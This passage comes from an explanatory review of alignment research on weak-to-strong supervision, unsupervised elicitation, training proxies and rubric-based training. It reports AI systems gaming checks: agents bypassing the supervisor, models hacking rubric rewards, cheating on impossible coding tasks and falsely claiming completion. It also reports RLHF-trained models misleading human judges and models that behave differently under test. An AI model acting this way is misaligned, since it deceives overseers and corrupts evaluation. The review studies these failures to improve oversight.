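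According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Whether a method carries over may therefore depend on whether the student already has the ability it relies on.

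The researchers had kept mathematics and code out of the search because agents found ways to solve both tasks without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. The mathematics data contained several proposed solutions to each problem, and the most common answer was often right, so one agent skipped the supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. The code data contained programs written by several language models. An agent worked out how to group the programs by model, then which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs.

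None of the researchers predicted what the agents found, even though they had tried to prevent shortcuts. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't use difficulty to guess the label.

Some shortcuts also passed the usual check for overfitting, which is to test on data from another source. The mathematics test included problems from AIME, a competition that was not a source of training problems. If the most common answer is usually right on AIME problems too, a method that counts answers will do well without judging the solutions. New data can expose a shortcut only if it lacks the pattern that the shortcut relies on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several domains at once and then testing on new datasets.

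They also checked whether the agents had piled up tricks that suited one dataset. The methods became more complex at first, but their complexity then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, although a short program can also exploit a quirk of the data.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. On the small models, this method had a PGR of 0.78. It corrects the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them:

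1. The untrained student compares two replies, A and B, under several wordings and in both orders. This gives a starting probability that A is better.
2. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on pairs like this one, partly from the supervisor's confidence and from how steady the student's preference is across wordings.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions then help to improve the labels, and the cycle runs twice.

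Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor prefers B and is right on 60% of such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation yields 42%, and the supervisor's label stands. The method can correct labels only when the student starts with clear preferences.

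On production data comparing the helpfulness of replies, the best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to change many labels, as in the 52% example. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and don't regard the result as evidence of a fundamental limit. They only asked the model for a single token, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or measuring the probability it assigned to longer continuations.

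According to the research post, the production trial tested the method with a PGR of 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97. News coverage made the trial sound more decisive than it was. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect vanished in production, and Anthropic also described the tested method as the agents' most effective.

The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It's also unclear whether methods always get worse with scale. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models because those models lacked the ability to use them. Some of these approaches might work on a larger model, but a search on small models would have discarded them.

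### When the supervisor faces unfamiliar data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a supervisor labels a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on. They took a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and had it label images from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blur or noise. They then trained a student on those labels and tested it on images with the same kind of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

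The same study then used naturally occurring shifts. The supervisor was AlexNet, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and the student was a much stronger image model. The table shows accuracy in percent. RAVEN, the researchers' proposed remedy, uses three supervisors here.

| Images | What changed | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (iWildCam) | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
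| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

With plain training, the student closed about 61% of the gap when there was no shift, but less than 2% on average under the three shifts. On the satellite images, it again performed worse than its supervisor.

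RAVEN uses several supervisors, because supervisors that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ greatly on unfamiliar data. The student trains on a weighted average of their answers, and the weights change during training. Suppose three supervisors put the chance that a photograph shows a fox at 90%, 60% and 20%. With equal weights, the student's target is 57%. If the weights then shift to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target rises to 74%.

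The weights shift towards supervisors whose answers are closer to the student's own predictions. At the start, those predictions are too poor to set the weights well, so RAVEN first trains the student with equal weights on examples where all the supervisors agree. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the method never used the correct labels to set the weights. If most supervisors shared the same mistake, the student would probably learn it during the first stage, and the weights would then shift towards the supervisors that made it.

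RAVEN raised the average PGR under the three shifts to about 16%, compared with about 10% from simply averaging the supervisors. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement. Adding more supervisors raised PGR to 19%, which still left most of the performance gap unrecovered. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and the researchers doubt that this captures how human experts differ from one another.

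The results on text looked better, but some of the gaps between supervisor and ceiling were tiny. In one test, a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones. It scored 25.7%, and the ceiling for a student with seven billion parameters was 27.6%, so RAVEN's PGR of 43% was a gain of less than one percentage point.

Jeon and colleagues also trained models to write replies, which Burns and colleagues had not done. Their supervisors had learned which replies people found helpful, and then judged which replies were harmless. GPT-4o compared the students' replies with reference replies. Plain training recovered 22% of the gap and RAVEN 59%. The figures were similar, at 23% and 53%, when supervisors were trained on harmlessness from the start. But the students in the shifted test had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage from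 the shift.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Changing the supervisor can also make a helpful method harmful. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B with two supervisors and tested the confidence loss, which trains a student partly on its own answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss raised PGR from 18% to 33% with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, but lowered it from 4% to −11% with the much weaker GPT-2. On science questions it raised PGR to about 60% with both supervisors, so testing only on those questions would not have revealed the problem.

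Their remedy is to let the student use its own answer only where a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly. The researchers train the classifier on other question sets that have known correct answers. The method raised PGR on BoolQ to 15% with GPT-2 and 41% with Qwen-1.8B. The classifier still helped when trained on any of three other question sets, so it carried over to new data, at least between sets of short questions.

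Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead predict when the supervisor is right. Their trust function is a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. They train the network on questions with known answers, apply it to a different dataset without known answers, and keep only the labels it rates most likely to be correct.

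The function was trained on MMLU exam questions and applied to five other multiple-choice sets, where 98% of the labels it kept were correct, although the supervisor was right only about half the time. In six of eight pairings of supervisor and student, the student did at least as well as one trained on correct labels. In mathematics, the function was trained on a standard problem set and applied to a harder one. A supervisor that solved about 4% of the test problems helped a larger student improve from 10.9% to 22.0%, while training on correct answers brought the student to 22.9%.

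The paper measures these gains from the student's score before training, which is a stricter baseline than the supervisor's score. In one pairing, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, and a student trained on correct labels 81.2%. Plain weak training raised the student's score to 74.7%. By the usual PGR formula, this student recovered 83% of the gap, but the untrained student had already recovered 81%. With the trust function, the student reached 80.9%.

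Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions worked on new questions from the same dataset and on new datasets with the same format, but they got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The signs of a correct answer inside the supervisor seem to depend partly on the answer's form. This limits the method where it would be most useful, on tasks without known answers, because those tasks often differ in form from tasks with many known answers.

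### Elicitation without labels

If a weak supervisor's labels can do harm, a developer might ignore them and rely on what the student already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, according to the model. The score for a set of labels is

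score = α × predictability − contradictions.

Predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others. The contradictions term counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two. Without the contradictions term, the search could score highly by giving every example the same label.

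ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks an example, has the model label it based on the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score goes up and may keep it even if the score goes down, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
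| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |

ICM also did better than human annotators at guessing an author's gender from a blog post. It matched the roughly 80% accuracy that correct labels gave, while the annotators reached 60%.

The researchers then built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. A person could have conveyed the preference with a handful of labels, but ICM can draw out only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning concepts it readily uses to sort the examples.

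ICM had more success than the agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a version of ICM to train a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained an assistant to maximize its scores. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with production-quality human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude Opus 4, rated the two about equally on average. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The comparison depends on that separate model's ratings, and the data and procedure differed from those of the 2026 trial, but the result makes it more plausible that the agents' method failed because of how the researchers questioned the model.

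Later work casts doubt on how much we can learn from the three standard tasks. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues nearly matched ICM with methods that need much less compute, such as feeding a model's own predictions back to it as examples. On Alpaca, the model scored within one percentage point of its result with correctly labelled examples after seeing a single example with a random label, so it apparently needed little more than a reminder of the format.

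Correct labels also regained their advantage when there were over ten times as many training examples. They raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while most of the low-compute methods gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size, partly because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. They also had difficulty reproducing it. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

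### Removing three conveniences from the test data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) identify three features of the standard datasets that real tasks may lack: truth is the most salient difference between the examples, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that lacked each of these features and tested methods that use no labels or only labels for an easy task.

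Some methods prompt the model, with or without examples. Others use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. To judge a claim, a probe compares the activity when the prompt ends with "true" and when it ends with "false". One unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches for a direction in that activity along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most. An easy-to-hard probe is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also separate true from false claims in harder material.

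The researchers tried to make truth less salient by adding distractions to pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Models are known to defer to stated opinions, which may be why mentioning the professor's view lowered accuracy the most.

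Some datasets already contain distracting features. Although the prompt clearly asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Labels based on political leaning are just as consistent and predictable as labels based on truth, so searching for coherent labels does not favor the true ones.

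The effect of unbalanced training data varied. CCS and PCA did much worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers. A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it never used the unbalanced data.

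To test questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the mathematics solutions very high or very low scores and the political statements middling ones. They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. If the mathematics scores were +4 or −4 and the political ones +1 or −1, in equal numbers, the share would be 94%. If both sets were +4 or −4, it would be 50%. Every method without full supervision scored below 60%. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's shorter account, one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

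The researchers hoped that combining approaches would help, so they trained probes on easy labels and unlabelled hard examples together. They also pooled up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on the easy task. Pooled PCA probes avoided the political distraction, but pooling did not solve the problem with news comments. No method did well on all three challenges.

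These results don't apply directly to weak-to-strong training, because Canavan and colleagues tested no weak-to-strong methods and finetuned no models. Their mixture of mathematics and politics is also artificial, and some methods simply learned to tell the two sources apart. However, they point out that some weak-to-strong methods use a confidence loss similar to CCS's training objective. The version that Burns and colleagues used also assumed balanced answers.

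### Which changes have been tested

| Change | Examples of tests | Results |
|---|---|---|
| New data, same kind of task | New hospitals and camera locations; other question sets; unbalanced or distracting examples | From full recovery with trust functions to students worse than their supervisors |
| New model | GPT-2 in place of Qwen-1.8B as supervisor; two trials on Claude Sonnet 4 | The confidence loss went from helpful to harmful on BoolQ; one trial found no clear gain, and the other matched human labels on average |
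| New kind of task | Chat preferences to mathematics and code; multiple choice to chess | One method carried over to both tasks and another failed on code; trust functions got worse |

Researchers have tested new data most often, and the results depend heavily on which data they chose. There is much less evidence on scale. Both trials on Claude Sonnet 4 used production data as well as a larger model, so neither isolates the effect of size. A cleaner experiment would keep the chat dataset fixed and repeat the agents' best method on a series of larger models.

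The tests on new kinds of task all used tasks with known answers. Without known answers, a failure could go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method sorted cases by some more salient feature rather than by whether the AI broke the law, its labels could still look confident and consistent.

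## Do the results carry over to open-ended, high-stakes work?

A developer who can't score a task might still hope that a model trained on many checkable tasks will do it well. Bowkis and colleagues trace this hope to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He named the need for verification as one remaining concern, but said that models already generalize a good deal beyond verifiable tasks. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but adds that models do worse on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. He also says that more work is verifiable than people think if you count the checkable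 parts of larger tasks.

The hope has a plausible mechanism. A model that trains only on chess can rely on tricks that work only in chess. If it also trains on proofs, software and laboratory protocols, it gains more from habits that help with all of them, such as checking an intermediate result or dropping a plan that has failed. Someone comparing two transit designs needs the same habits.

Models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this skill may owe little to transfer from mathematics and code. People can judge writing well enough to train models on their ratings, so the skill may come from direct training on human feedback or on a model's critiques of its own work. If so, it is not evidence that models will do well at fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

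### What a training proxy has to do

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the task that matters, from the training proxy, an easier task that developers train on instead. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The two tasks look alike, and an agent that predicts results well may have learned what makes models honest.

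But the proxy has all the faults of the evaluations it is based on. If some models behave better when they recognize a test, an agent could predict every result correctly by learning only how models behave when tested, and then design experiments that a dishonest model would pass.

Relying on a proxy requires three things to be true:

1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
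2. That link still holds after deployment, when the agent meets situations unlike its training.
3. The agent's skill itself survives the change.

In the honesty example, the first fails if the evaluations never measured honesty. The second fails if the evaluations measured honesty in today's models but a later model recognizes them as tests. The third fails if the later model is so different that the agent can no longer predict its results at all.

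Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training an agent on data from deployment, which should help it keep its skill. But if the new data can only be scored on the proxy, more training won't show whether the proxy still tracks the true task.

The first requirement is the hardest to check because measuring the link requires scoring both tasks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a safety assessment, and reviewers can check only 800 of them and find 98% correct. The agent then got between 784 and 984 of the 1,000 decisions right, and checking the same 800 more carefully won't narrow that range much.

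Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it or find a way to score the true task. A slow, resource-intensive oversight protocol might be enough to score the true task, because developers could still train on an easier-to-score proxy and use the protocol to test whether the proxy had worked. The protocol would have to handle correlated evidence and subtasks that need judgement, which existing protocols don't do well.

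### When there is no second attempt

A task can be hard to judge without being dangerous to get wrong. In science, for example, later experiments have corrected many poor judgements. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they aren't. It may not work at all for deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe, because the decisive test would be to put the system where it could do serious harm. If the assessment was too optimistic, the harm might come before anyone found the mistake.

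A city can change badly set bus fares the next year. A badly placed tunnel is much harder to undo, but the city can still learn from the mistake before it builds another. A developer that releases a system able to resist correction may not have the chance to use what it learned.

Error rates that would be excellent elsewhere can be too high for high-stakes work. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. If each assessment independently has a 2% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 generations is about 33%.

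Testing can't easily establish that a system's failure rate is very low. If a system fails none of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions like those in real use.

Developers can safely test their methods on today's weaker models, which often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on these models may stop working once models surpass human level. Even when the stakes are high, developers can sometimes correct mistakes by releasing a system in stages and withdrawing it at the first sign of trouble, provided that sign comes early enough.

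### From safety benchmarks to open-ended audits

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the best evidence so far that gains on narrow benchmarks can carry over more widely. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

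The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 0% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

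The researchers also scored each method on a benchmark the agents never saw. For prompt injection, in which a text contains hidden instructions to the model reading it, the unseen benchmark gave the model tools, which the agents' benchmarks did not. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten behaviours.

Another test used Petri, a tool in which one model writes a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

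The breadth of tasks seems to have mattered, since the gains did not generalize when agents tuned their methods on a single benchmark. This fits the optimists' emphasis on widening the set of training tasks.

Still, the transfer was limited in scope. For power seeking, the unseen benchmark was a set of new games from a collection the agents had already used. Petri's scenarios were new, but they tested a predefined behaviour, and another model could score them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to tell whether a fix had worked. They say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

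Their check for side effects was also weak. The models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check because the samples were too small to detect drops below roughly 11 to 13 points.

Larger tests can also miss side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes five models trained to sound warmer. The models' error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed users' false beliefs more often, yet they did as well as before on standard benchmarks.

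In a second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment on Petri, against 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the earlier production trial of a weak-to-strong method, which found no clear gain. But this time the agent was optimizing the Petri score directly, so the score is not an independent test.

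### Turning open-ended answers into checklists

Instead of relying on transfer, developers can try to make the open-ended task itself checkable. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits a method called Rubrics as Rewards, by Gunjal and others, with extending reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by means of criteria written for each question. A language model acting as grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The version in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calculates the score as

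score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose a patient asks about a headache after a fall. The rubric might give 5 points for saying when to go to hospital, 3 for asking about blood-thinning medicine and 2 for explaining what to watch for overnight. An answer that does only the first and last scores 7 out of 10. The rubric decomposes grading into separate checks and recombines the results simply by adding the points.

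Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well rubric-based training works in medicine and science. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model once with a weaker grader and once with a stronger one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the grader's decisions.

| | Weaker grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
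|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| Newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

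With the weaker grader, the model increasingly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. For example, the grader would accept an answer with only one of two required elements, or credit a point the answer only implied. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. The HealthBench result with the stronger grader is evidence for rubrics, because physicians wrote that test's criteria and the model never trained on them.

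The rubrics were a bigger problem. On the medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model 85.8% of the time. Without a rubric, the same kinds of judge preferred the original 78.4% of the time. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

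Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance (76.1% to 22.5%), so a rising score there may partly reflect the same flaw. A rubric for transit plans could reward any plan that discusses maintenance, flooding and disabled passengers, even if the plan picks the wrong route.

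All the judges in this comparison were language models, and they may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per set-up, and they describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline in quality as a correlation.

Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* revises them during training in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* measures gaming as the gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger judge's, and warns that even the stronger judge isn't ground truth. An overseer of the most capable model available would have no stronger judge for this comparison.

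### Training on approval

Before rubrics came into wide use, developers trained models for open-ended tasks mainly on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this kind of training could make wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

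Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. People also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted wrong answers 24.1 points more often than before on the stories, in one of the two set-ups, and 18.3 points more often on the programs. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

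A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on much of this. They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model in training could therefore often do no better than guess. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

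Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story set-ups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or the smaller changes must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

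The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software. They had also hidden the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source.

The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. But the dispute does suggest that such answers are more likely on hard-to-supervise tasks, because training improved accuracy when the reward could depend on the truth, and on those tasks it often can't. The original set-up still differs from those tasks in an important way. The model being trained usually didn't have the facts either, whereas a capable research agent might know the truth and find it easier to defend than a falsehood. Neither team tested a well-informed model with a badly informed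 grader.

Skill at winning approval can carry over from a simulation to real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write product descriptions using feedback from a simulated audience. Real people preferred the trained model's descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They were asked which description made them more likely to buy, not which was more accurate.

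False claims of success also occur on tasks that developers can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 company reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished the task. The companies could count these cases only because they knew no honest solution existed.

### Research graded by people who had already done it

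Agents have beaten people at research that can be scored automatically, including the weak-to-strong benchmark on which nine copies of Claude nearly closed the performance gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

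The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. In the data project, the agent tried a few detection methods that didn't work and concluded that no method of that type could work.

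The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second attempt at the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

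Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

The results count against the idea that skill at checkable research automatically brings skill at open-ended research. They don't show the danger that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, research that looks convincing but is wrong. An overseer would have had little trouble rejecting these papers, which were plainly poor, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in them.

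### Two proposed tests

Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to study fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise while still having a standard to score answers against. One is to choose tasks that experts can judge reliably but other people can't. This extends sandwiching to questions without a clear answer key, such as which of two transit plans to choose. Researchers could pick cases with heavily correlated evidence and test which protocol handles it best.

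A study of this kind has to measure separately how often overseers are right when the model is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* shows why, using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers. When a model split the questions into subtasks and suggested answers, people's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also recognized 84.9% of AI agents' unsafe plans, down from 89.7% without help. The comparison was not designed to prove that the assistance caused these changes.

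The expert's verdict can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues describe trials in which two committees of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Even if experts were always right, the test would only cover work that some person already understands. A protocol that helps a layperson judge as well as a planner might not help a planner judge an argument that no human can follow.

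The other proposal is to use research finished after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorized the results, but the researchers know them. They could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and compare its progress with what the original team achieved. They could also train agents on several proxies and see which best predicts success on the finished projects. Older, weaker models would have more finished research to work on, because their training data ends earlier.

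That would directly test the first requirement for a proxy, which almost no other experiment does. But finished projects aren't a fair sample of research. Teams tend to abandon questions that lead nowhere and publish answers that they and their reviewers found convincing. If everyone involved shared a mistake, an agent that avoided it would get a lower score. An agent might also take a sound route that the team never considered, and someone would have to judge it without an answer to compare it with. Experimenters would also have to keep the agent from finding the published results online. A proxy that works for an older model on human-level problems may stop working for a newer model on harder ones.

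Neither test can reproduce irreversible stakes, since researchers can always discard a bad result and try again. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which one team has an agent hide errors in research and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss, and how serious they are. But planted errors may differ from those that training produces by accident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that their own models had learned to give without being deliberately trained to mislead.
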